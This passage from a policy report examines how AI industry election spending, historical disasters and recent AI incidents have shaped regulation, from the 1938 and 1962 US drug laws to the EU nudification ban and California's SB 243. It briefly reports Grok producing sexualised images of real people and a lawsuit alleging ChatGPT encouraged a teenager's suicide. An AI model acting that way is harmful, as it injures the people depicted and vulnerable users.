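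Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. But Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He also supported a moratorium on data centres, which Bores did not, according to Encode AI. Leading the Future had campaigned against an author of an AI law, but the winner was not an opponent of such laws. It is also unclear how much the campaign contributed to Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and the advertisements against Bores seemed mainly to make Bores better known. During the campaign, each network had a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

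The general election results are no clearer. These figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | Groups wanting lighter rules | Groups wanting stronger rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz |
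| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel |

The Democrat won all five races, regardless of which side of the AI industry was paying. Democrats also won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so party explains these results better than AI policy does. Andrews made an issue of her opponent's backers by calling the opponent "Data Center Darline", but nobody can tell how many votes the nickname won.

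Overall win rates are even less informative, because a committee can raise its rate by backing safe candidates. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Leading the Future also spent most of its roughly $10 million in the general election on safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

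### Advertisements that leave out AI

Voters often could not tell that an advertisement was about AI policy. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most of the AI super PACs' advertisements did not explicitly mention AI. One from Leading the Future's Republican arm promoted a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

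Democratic candidates were more willing to raise the subject. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and put the cost at about $60 million. It had found only two advertisements mentioning the big technology companies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against those companies, and its count covers much more than AI regulation, including electricity bills and tax breaks. Still, professionals on both sides seem to have judged that candidates could win votes by attacking the industry but not by defending it.

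Candidate races are therefore weak evidence about how an AI law would fare. Voters weigh AI against every other issue when they choose a candidate, many never heard the case against regulation, and the leading candidates in Manhattan broadly agreed on regulation. Neither Bores's defeat nor Graham's shows whether voters would pass or reject an AI safety law.

The money may matter more to politicians than to voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input would be targeted. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on attacks against Bores might drop a bill even if the advertisements changed no votes. But Public First's $15 million sent the opposite signal, and the industry's losses in November may have made its threats less frightening.

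### No full campaign against an AI law so far

As of December 2026, no statewide or national restriction on AI appears to have gone to a popular vote against a full paid opposition campaign. The data centre measures that voters backed that November were local, and opponents of a restriction on AI models would have different arguments.

Proposition 37 offers a rough idea of what such a campaign could do. Its share of the final vote was 12 to 18 points below its September support, depending on the poll. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% of likely voters supported compulsory safety testing and 65% supported a formal review before release. The same fall would leave testing with 53% to 59%, enough to pass, and review with 47% to 53%, which could pass or fail.

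Those figures may understate the chances of passing regulation, because its supporters could probably pay for a proper campaign. By late June, groups favouring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections and groups favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to Rogelberg. That is closer to the balance in Massachusetts than to the one in California in 2012, but it might not last once a law threatened specific products. Google, Meta and OpenAI could easily match the app companies' $200 million. Much of the money for safety rules depends on Anthropic, which the law would also regulate and which might not pay to pass rules stricter than it wants.

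## Which past events turned public worry into enforced rules

Wealthy industries have sometimes failed to stop restrictive laws, often soon after a disaster. American drug companies had held off a bill for more than a year when, in July 1962, newspapers reported that the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Congress unanimously passed a version of the bill less than three months later. But after a gunman killed 20 children at a Connecticut school in 2012, the Senate rejected expanded background checks for gun buyers, which about nine in ten Americans supported.

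### How an event might lead to a law

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, experts and campaigners know about a problem but most people ignore it. Then something alarms the public, and people become confident that society can fix it. Their enthusiasm fades as they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then drops, often because another issue has come along, and the problem gets only occasional attention after that. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurts a minority and most people benefit from whatever causes it.

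On Downs's account, supporters of a restrictive rule need to pass it while people are alarmed and haven't yet thought much about the cost. But he also noted that agencies and programmes created in that period often outlast the public's interest. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his issue-attention cycle on American federal organisations and found that the government reorganised most in a policy area when public concern was at its peak or just after it. That fits the cycle, although it doesn't show that the concern caused the reorganisation.

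The political scientist John Kingdon argued in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* that a law becomes likely only when three things coincide: officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable. Each has its own causes, and the opportunity usually closes quickly, so luck and preparation matter. The book drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

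To see why preparation matters, suppose each of the three is in place one month in five, independently of the others (the numbers are invented). All three would coincide in one month out of 125, or about once a decade. If campaigners always have a proposal ready, only the other two have to coincide, which would happen in one month out of 25.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful, hit a particular place or group, and become known to the public and officials at about the same time. An industry that prefers to deal with regulators quietly therefore has little time to prepare. Birkland found that the effects of disasters depended partly on who was organised to use them. Scientists and engineers had long pressed for better earthquake policy and could use each new earthquake to argue for it. No comparable group pressed for better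 hurricane policy, and hurricanes produced less policy debate.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

In 1933 American officials and legal advisers drafted a replacement for the weak food and drug law of 1906. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, David Cavers, one of the advisers, described the bill's next five years in Congress as "a campaign of attrition". Hardly anyone outside the affected industries and some women's organisations followed it. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers blamed the lack of attention on newspapers' fear of losing advertising and President Franklin Roosevelt's reluctance to make the bill a priority.

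The industries could probably have defeated the bill. Cavers thought they held back because openly defeating it might have made their customers trust them less, so they tried to narrow it instead. Senators from North Carolina and Missouri, the home states of the companies behind Vicks and Listerine, led an effort to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from seizing a mislabelled medicine in several places at once. They won 44 to 29, and the vote didn't follow party lines.

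In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that treats infections. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze, and had checked the product's appearance, flavour and fragrance but not its toxicity. The product killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*.

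The FDA says it assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to finding the rest. They recovered almost the entire stock. The FDA could legally seize it only because the label was false. The company had called it an "elixir", a word that properly applies to solutions containing alcohol, and it contained none.

None of the bills then before Congress would have required the company to test the product first. After the deaths, sponsors added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, an official report presented the deaths as avoidable and included a letter and photograph about a child who had died. Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, eight months after the first deaths.

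The deaths had much less effect on the parts of the bill that the industries cared about most. Months after the deaths, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which had weaker penalties and wanted to keep the job. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead arsenate, won a new way to challenge the FDA's rules in court, although it was softened in the final negotiations.

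Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), discuss a popular story about laws like this one, in which a shocking event rouses the public and the outcry forces politicians to act. Cavers's account fits only part of that story. Newspapers and radio stations warned people about the medicine, but he suspected that only a small fraction of the public knew about the law even after it passed. The deaths seem to have mattered mainly because they gave officials and a few members of Congress an argument that nobody wanted to oppose in public. Cavers was an insider and admitted he was biased, but Carpenter's later work also gives officials a large role. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, that work documents how the FDA's staff exploited opportunities to expand their influence.

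### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, wanted to make medicines cheaper. His subcommittee on monopolies began hearings in 1959 and heard about enormous markups. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann recalls that a former drug company executive unexpectedly complained about misleading advertisements and said some of the products didn't work. The 1938 law required drugs to be safe but didn't explicitly require them to be effective.

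Kefauver introduced his bill in April 1961. It gave the FDA more control over drug testing, but the most disputed parts, on patents and licensing, would have let competitors sell cheaper versions sooner. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed the bill.

President John F. Kennedy's administration had other priorities. Wilbur Cohen, who was in charge of health legislation, says in the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974) that the patent question was "problem number 37". When his department testified that September, it supported Kefauver's aims but not his bill.

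By spring 1962 Kefauver's own subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions. Kennedy asked Cohen to work out a compromise on them with Kefauver. Cohen told Kennedy that this wouldn't gain a single vote and that he would do it only if ordered to. Instead, Cohen negotiated for the administration with Lloyd Cutler, who represented the drug companies, and a lawyer for the Judiciary Committee's Republicans. They met next to the committee chairman's office, without anyone from Kefauver's staff. Cohen didn't enjoy it much, but he thought bargaining with Cutler was quicker than bargaining with senators who would have to consult him.

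The German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors in more than 40 countries also prescribed it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency about a month earlier, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than science and sent the application back as incomplete. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. The FDA still had not approved the drug in late 1961, when a doctor in Germany and another in Australia independently linked it to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. German pharmacies then stopped selling it.

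Few Americans noticed the thalidomide disaster at first. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, went to Europe to investigate and warned the FDA and Congress in spring 1962, but the press carried only a couple of reports. Senator Kefauver's staff then leaked the story of Kelsey's role to the Washington Post. According to Capital & Main, it appeared on the front page on 15 July under the headline "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". By then Germans had known about the danger for about eight months. The disaster became a focusing event in the United States only after Kefauver, whose bill had stalled, had his staff take the story to a newspaper.

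In August Kennedy warned people to check their medicine cabinets for thalidomide. The company had sent the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called research, and they had given it to as many as 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. Swann counts 17 affected births in the United States, about ten of them from this supposed trial, compared with 8,000 to 10,000 worldwide.

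Congress passed the drug law in October 1962 without a single vote against it. TIME's *New Drug Law* (1962) reported that congressional leaders had heard the public's anguish and feared it would turn into indignation. Companies now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA actively approved it. They also had to give the agency evidence from animal tests before trying a drug on people. The FDA would inspect their factories at least every two years.

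Kefauver did not get the lower prices he wanted. *Orphans in the Market* notes that Congress had removed most of the measures meant to increase price competition, and TIME expected some prices to rise by a few cents.

The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug is effective, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the requirement wouldn't have kept it off the market, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the old law. The demand for such proof came out of Kefauver's hearings, before the public alarm. After the news broke, Kefauver added provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another disaster like thalidomide, and Congress passed the old and new parts together. An incident could similarly help pass an AI bill that wouldn't have prevented it, but the resulting law might address the wrong danger.

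Without thalidomide, Congress might still have passed the compromise that the drug companies had accepted in June, but there is little reason to think it would have strengthened that compromise. The historian who interviewed Cohen doubted that any law would have passed at all.

### Mad cows and modified crops

British officials identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986 and spent most of the next decade telling people that beef was safe. In March 1996 ministers announced that ten people had developed a new, fatal brain disease and that infected beef was the most likely cause. The European Union banned exports of British beef a week later. It could act that fast because it already had powers to control animal diseases.

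The first large shipments of American genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in autumn 1996. They hadn't made anybody ill, but officials were vouching for their safety, as they had for beef before it was linked to a fatal brain disease in people. Support for modified food fell between 1996 and 1999 in the European Union's Eurobarometer surveys, and British supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

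The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops after October 1998. The following June, five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block approvals until there were stricter rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients. Approvals didn't resume until 2004.

A company needed permission to sell a new crop, so governments could stop it by withholding their votes, without passing a moratorium. The European Commission chose not to force approvals through. Restricting the crops would have been much harder if they had been legal by default. A licensing system for AI models would give supporters of restriction the same advantage, although they would first have to get it passed.

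It is hard to say how much BSE contributed to the halt, because environmental groups were already campaigning against modified crops and several governments had their own doubts. The disease probably made people less willing to believe reassurances about food, rather than persuading them that modified soybeans were dangerous. An AI company could likewise lose the public's trust because of something another technology company did.

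### Fukushima and the German reactors

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Four days later the German government said it would take the country's seven oldest reactors offline for three months. On 30 June the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

Chancellor Angela Merkel's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima was largely a return to a policy her coalition had just abandoned. Germans had been protesting against nuclear power since the 1970s, and most of them already disliked it before the accident. A centre-left government had legislated for a gradual phase-out in 2002. Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in autumn 2010, against majority opinion and less than five months before Fukushima.

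She also had an urgent political reason. Baden-Württemberg, a rich state her party had governed for almost 58 years, held an election 16 days after the accident. Her party lost power there anyway, and the Greens led a state government for the first time. In April, Germany's main association of energy companies called for a phase-out too, over the objections of its two largest nuclear operators.

After the Fukushima accident, France kept its reactors running and Britain kept its plans to build more. Neither had a majority as hostile to nuclear power as Germany's, a large Green party about to win a state election, or a phase-out law to return to. If the accident alone had been enough to change policy, the three countries' policies should have moved closer together.

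### Disasters that produced no national law

A proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate in April 2013, despite conditions that seem likely to move a legislature. In December 2012, 20 young children and six adults had been murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Polls put support for checks on all gun buyers at around 90%, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation already ran checks on people who bought from licensed dealers. Two senators, one from each party, proposed extending the checks to gun shows and online sales. The vote was 54 to 46 in favor, six short of the 60 needed.

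Gun owners' groups were well organised, and many of their members voted on the issue. Opponents also pointed out that the gunman had used weapons his mother had bought legally, so the new checks wouldn't have stopped him. The effectiveness test introduced in 1962 was just as poorly matched to the thalidomide case, but nobody with power had wanted to make that argument.

A Gallup poll soon after the vote found that 65% thought the Senate should have passed the measure, still a large majority but well below 90%. The question was about a real bill that one party's leaders had mostly opposed, not just about whether background checks were a good idea.

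Several states, including Connecticut and New York, tightened their gun laws within months. In 2022, after another school shooting, Congress passed a modest law that added checks for buyers under 21. The failure in the 2013 vote was therefore limited to the federal level and lasted about nine years.

The credit-reporting company Equifax announced in September 2017 that hackers had stolen personal records through a known flaw it had failed to fix. The theft affected about 147 million Americans by the final count. Many Americans were already worried about their data. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 91% of adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use their personal information, and 64% wanted government to do more to regulate advertisers' use of it. These figures closely resemble those in today's polls on AI.

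After the Equifax breach, Congress held angry hearings and, in 2018, gave people the right to freeze their credit records for free. A freeze helps people protect themselves but doesn't restrict what companies collect. A general privacy law stalled over whether it should override state laws and whether people could sue companies that broke it. A compromise passed a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House. Part of the trouble was that the harm was hard to see, since someone whose identity was stolen in 2019 had no way of knowing whether the thief had used Equifax's data.

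In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying dangerous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Residents had to leave their homes, and television viewers across the country saw the black cloud that rose when crews burned off vinyl chloride. Less than a month later Ohio's two senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican JD Vance, introduced a bill that would have required more equipment to detect overheating wheel bearings, two-person crews and larger fines. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both supported it.

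The rail safety bill introduced after the East Palestine derailment passed a Senate committee by 16 votes to 11 in May 2023, with only two Republicans in favour, and hadn't reached the full Senate when that Congress ended in January 2025. Railway companies argued that some of its requirements had nothing to do with the accident. Nobody had died in the derailment, and within a few months most of the country had stopped thinking about it. This fits Downs's account well. Even support from the leaders of both parties wasn't enough once attention had moved on, because most of the senators who disliked the bill never had to vote against it.

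### Comparing the cases

| Event | Opinion beforehand | Decision | What enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Little attention to drug law | Law after 8 months | FDA review before sale |
| Thalidomide, reported in US in July 1962 | Some interest in drug prices | Passed in under 3 months | FDA approval and inspections |
| BSE announcement, 1996 | Growing distrust of food officials | Halt on new modified crops after about 2½ years | Governments withheld approval |
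| Fukushima, 2011 | Most Germans already against nuclear power | Phase-out vote in under 4 months | Fixed closing dates for each reactor |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | About 90% for wider background checks | Senate rejected them after 4 months | No new federal rule |
| Equifax, 2017 | 91% felt consumers had lost control of their data | No general privacy law in 7 years | Lawsuits and settlements under older laws |
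| East Palestine, 2023 | Little attention to rail safety | Bill stalled in the Senate | Existing rail rules and settlements |

Large majorities beforehand didn't decide the outcome. The two cases with the most lopsided polls both failed, and the American drug laws passed even though few people had been following the subject. The table below covers six other possible explanations, though several of its entries are judgement calls.

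| Condition | Elixir | Thalidomide | Modified food | German reactors | Sandy Hook | Equifax | East Palestine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes | Yes | No | Abroad | Yes | No | Partly |
| Clear culprit | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Rule already drafted | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Agency able to enforce it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
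| Divided or weakened industry | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| No partisan split | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Visible victims and a clear culprit don't explain why some events led to enforced rules and others didn't. Sandy Hook had especially sympathetic victims, and the railroad responsible for the East Palestine derailment was well known, but both events are among the failures. A drafted rule and a capable agency look useful, perhaps necessary, but they aren't sufficient, since Sandy Hook had both.

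What the industry stood to gain or lose from regulation fits the outcomes best. TIME predicted that the 1962 law would make little difference to the leading drug companies, whose standards were already high, but that some weaker competitors might go out of business. In the 1930s, Cavers says, a growing number of large advertisers decided that only the FDA could control the "black sheep" among them. European supermarkets could sell food without modified ingredients. The railways, by contrast, had little to gain from stricter railway rules.

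An industry that has just lost will always look weak, so explaining its loss by its weakness risks circular reasoning. Drug companies seemed strong in June 1962, when their lawyer was helping to rewrite the bill. An industry's unity is better judged before the event, by how much different companies would gain or lose under the proposed rule. AI companies are more divided than the railways were, with money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president on opposite sides of the 2026 elections. But that division could disappear if a bill threatened both companies.

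The lack of a partisan split also fits these cases fairly well. The drug laws had supporters and opponents in both parties, and the German vote was lopsided because Merkel's coalition had changed sides. But whether the parties split depends partly on the other conditions, since politicians have more reason to oppose a bill if a united industry is offering to help them.

Seven cases can't show which of the six conditions are necessary, because six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. The cases also come from very different political systems. The 54 Senate votes for background checks in 2013 would have been enough in most of the world's legislatures, and European governments could keep genetically modified crops out by taking no action. The default outcome when nobody acts may matter as much as anything in the table.

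### The disasters that people forget

Choosing well-known cases makes events seem more powerful than they are, even if the list includes some failures. People remember Elixir Sulfanilamide largely because a famous law followed it.

They are much less likely to remember "jake", a ginger extract that poor Americans drank for its alcohol during Prohibition. *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia* (Wilcox, 2008) describes how jake paralysed the legs of tens of thousands of people in 1930, after bootleggers adulterated it with an industrial chemical that nobody then knew to be poisonous. Investigators found the cause and traced the product to a Boston firm. Its two partners got fines and probation, though one eventually went to prison. A victims' association that claimed 30,000 members asked for federal compensation but received none.

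The law didn't change after jake harmed people who drank it. Companies still didn't have to test what they sold, and seven years later the untested Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people. Wilcox thinks the public responded differently to the two cases because neighbours blamed jake's victims for drinking it, and many of the victims blamed themselves. The Elixir's victims had taken a medicine. The condition for enforced rules should therefore be "victims whom people don't blame" rather than "visible victims", and someone harmed while using an AI system for something disreputable may not count.

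The seven cases above suggest how an event can lead to a law, but they don't show how often this happens, because they overrepresent disasters that changed the law and nobody has a full list of those that didn't. Suppose a country has 200 serious accidents in a generation, and ten of them, or 5%, lead to strict new laws. If a historian writes a book about eight of those ten and four well-known accidents that didn't change the law, two-thirds of the accidents in the book will have led to strict new laws.

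When a law does pass, people can also give an event too much credit for it. Cavers says there was seldom any reason, during the five years, to doubt that some new food and drug law would pass, so the Elixir deaths should get credit only for the law's safety requirement for new drugs. Germany would probably have closed its reactors without Fukushima, but later.

Laws written in a hurry may also be bad ones, and even a rule that passes in eight months can shape an industry for most of a century. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that Congress adopted animal testing in haste in 1938, that animals poorly predict how people will react to a drug, and that drug development has suffered ever since. Many scientists would dispute this, and animal tests would certainly have caught diethylene glycol.

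### From passing a law to enforcing it

The United States had a drug law long before 1938, but officials often couldn't enforce it. Cavers describes Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that its maker sold to diabetics as a treatment. Anyone who took it in place of insulin could die. The government prosecuted the maker, but the law covered only claims that were both false and fraudulent, and the court acquitted him. Each time a grower fought a case over excessive lead or arsenic on fruit, the FDA had to persuade a jury that a seemingly tiny amount was dangerous.

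The 1938 law required companies to bring evidence to the FDA before selling a new drug. But the FDA still had to object within 60 days to block a sale, and a less stubborn official than Kelsey might have let thalidomide through. After 1962 a company had to wait for the FDA's approval. Delay then hurt the company instead of the public, so the company had a strong reason to cooperate. AI regulators would face the same difference between approving models before release and looking for violations afterwards.

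Drugs already on sale were harder to regulate. In 1966 the FDA began reviewing the effectiveness of drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. It reviewed about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 ineffective, but the work lasted into the 1980s, long after most people had forgotten about thalidomide. *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions* (Nachlis, 2018) describes repeated, halting attempts to control psychiatric drugs already on the market. Although the FDA was among the strongest regulators in the world at the time, it was much better at keeping new drugs off the market than at restricting those doctors already used.

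Some rules are passed but not enforced at all. In November 2016, Nevada's voters narrowly approved background checks on private gun sales, the same kind of rule that the Senate had rejected after Sandy Hook. The measure required sellers to have the checks run through the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which refused to do them. The state's attorney general, who had opposed the measure, declared it unenforceable. Sellers could not comply with the law until the legislature rewrote it in 2019.

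## What AI incidents have done to opinion and law so far

AI incidents have led to binding rules on sexual images made without consent and on chatbots that talk to children. Almost everyone already disapproved of these harms, so the incidents seem to have mattered mainly because they got politicians to act. Incidents that point to broader risks, such as people losing control of AI systems, have so far had less effect on American law.

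### Fake nudes at two high schools

On 2 October 2023, 14-year-old Elliston Berry of Aledo, Texas, learned that someone had used AI to turn photos of her into fake nudes. Within a day, edited photos of nine girls were going around her school, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* (2025). The same month, 15-year-old Francesca Mani of New Jersey found that classmates had done the same to her.

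Many states banned sharing real nude photos without consent, but many of those laws didn't cover fakes. Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, began contacting politicians that December. Senator Ted Cruz's office replied in April 2024 and drafted what became the Take It Down Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent, and it requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

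Few members of Congress disagreed with the bill's aim, but it still nearly failed. *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse* (Chow, 2025) describes how legislators put it into a spending deal in December 2024, which collapsed when Elon Musk and Donald Trump opposed the deal. Cruz then became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and his staff persuaded Snapchat and Meta to support the bill. Melania Trump's backing helped it get floor time in the House, which passed it 409 to 2. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, about 19 and a half months after Berry saw the pictures.

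The companies had little reason to oppose the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that supported it, told Chow that the companies liked that it didn't change Section 230, which protects platforms from being sued over what users post. The Act also does little to restrict AI itself. It punishes people who publish the images and requires platforms to remove them, but developers can still release tools that make them.

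Prosecutors won the first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2026, when an Ohio man who had used more than 100 AI models to make sexual images of women and minors pleaded guilty, according to *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, 2026).

Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule. Critics had warned that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was too weak to enforce it. The FTC began enforcement in May 2026 and opened a website for complaints (FTC (2026)). It then warned 12 companies offering AI image tools that they seemed to have no proper way for victims to request removal, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. The letters mention penalties of up to $53,088 per violation but are not formal findings that anyone broke the law.

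### Grok and the European ban

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photos. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total for men, women and children at just over three million.

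YouGov's *AI tools should not be allowed to make undressed images, say Britons* found during the scandal that 96% of respondents thought companies should not let AI make "undressed" images of children, and 87% said the same about adults. It had no earlier figures for those questions. Musk was unpopular with 73% of Britons and X with 65%, much as in earlier surveys, so the scandal didn't visibly damage either reputation, perhaps because both were already so bad. With 96% agreement, later events could also hardly increase opposition to the images of children.

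Officials acted much faster than in the school cases. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and X announced restrictions on the tool within days, though reports suggested they didn't fully work (Taylor Wessing (2026)). The European Commission also began investigating X that month under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

That law covered Grok because Grok was part of X. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the law did not cover stand-alone "nudification" apps. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and a chance to fill it. That chance was the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's AI Act that the Commission had proposed weeks before the scandal.

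| Date | Step towards the ban |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| Mid-January 2026 | About 50 members of the European Parliament call for a ban |
| March 2026 | Parliament adds a ban to its version of the Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and national governments reach a deal |
| 8 July 2026 | The Omnibus is signed |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
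| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

These dates come mainly from stiripesurse.ro's *Nudification blocks*, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) and ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The ban took about six months from scandal to signature, less than a third of the time the Take It Down Act took. Its supporters saved time by adding it to a bill already in progress.

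Parliament approved the bill containing the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The vote doesn't measure support for the ban alone, because the bill also gave companies more time to meet other duties under the AI Act. Some legislators may have voted for the ban to get the delay, or the other way round.

The EU ban restricts AI systems more directly than the American law does. In the EU, nobody may sell or use a system to make child sexual abuse material, or to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Companies can still offer general image generators if they build in adequate safeguards.

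Fines for breaking the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It was still consulting on guidelines for the ban, with comments open until January 2027.

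Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the EU's ban took effect. The ten had received more than six million visits from the EU in October, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge a ban, although the sites' operators had known since July that it was coming.

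The Commission's investigation of X is a better test of enforcement, because it began in January and was still unresolved in December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) examines the three annual risk reports X had filed under that law. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The new ban covers apps that the older law couldn't, but it will depend on some of the same officials being willing to confront large American companies.

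### Minnesota's ban in court

Minnesota almost unanimously passed its own nudification ban in spring 2026. Legislators had introduced the bill in 2025, before the Grok scandal, so the scandal may have helped it pass but didn't inspire it. The law took effect on 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation.

xAI sued five days before that date, arguing that the ban restricted free speech. A judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its signing to ask, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Trump administration's Justice Department supported the company (Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). On 2 October an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

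The law had been in force for two months. Few AI rules could have more popular support, but popular support doesn't protect a law from a constitutional challenge. Bans on certain AI outputs are especially open to free speech claims in the United States. A rule requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities wouldn't forbid a particular kind of picture, though it might face other legal objections.

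### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Few people knew of the case until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on "companion chatbots", which are designed to maintain something like a personal relationship with the user.

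That August, while the bill was before the legislature, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died in April. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, about 19 and a half months after Setzer's death and a year after Garcia's lawsuit. New York had already passed a shorter law on AI companions in May.

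SB 243 requires companies to have and publish a procedure for responding when users mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a child, its chatbot must tell the child every three hours to take a break and remind them that it isn't human. The company must also take steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images for the child. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

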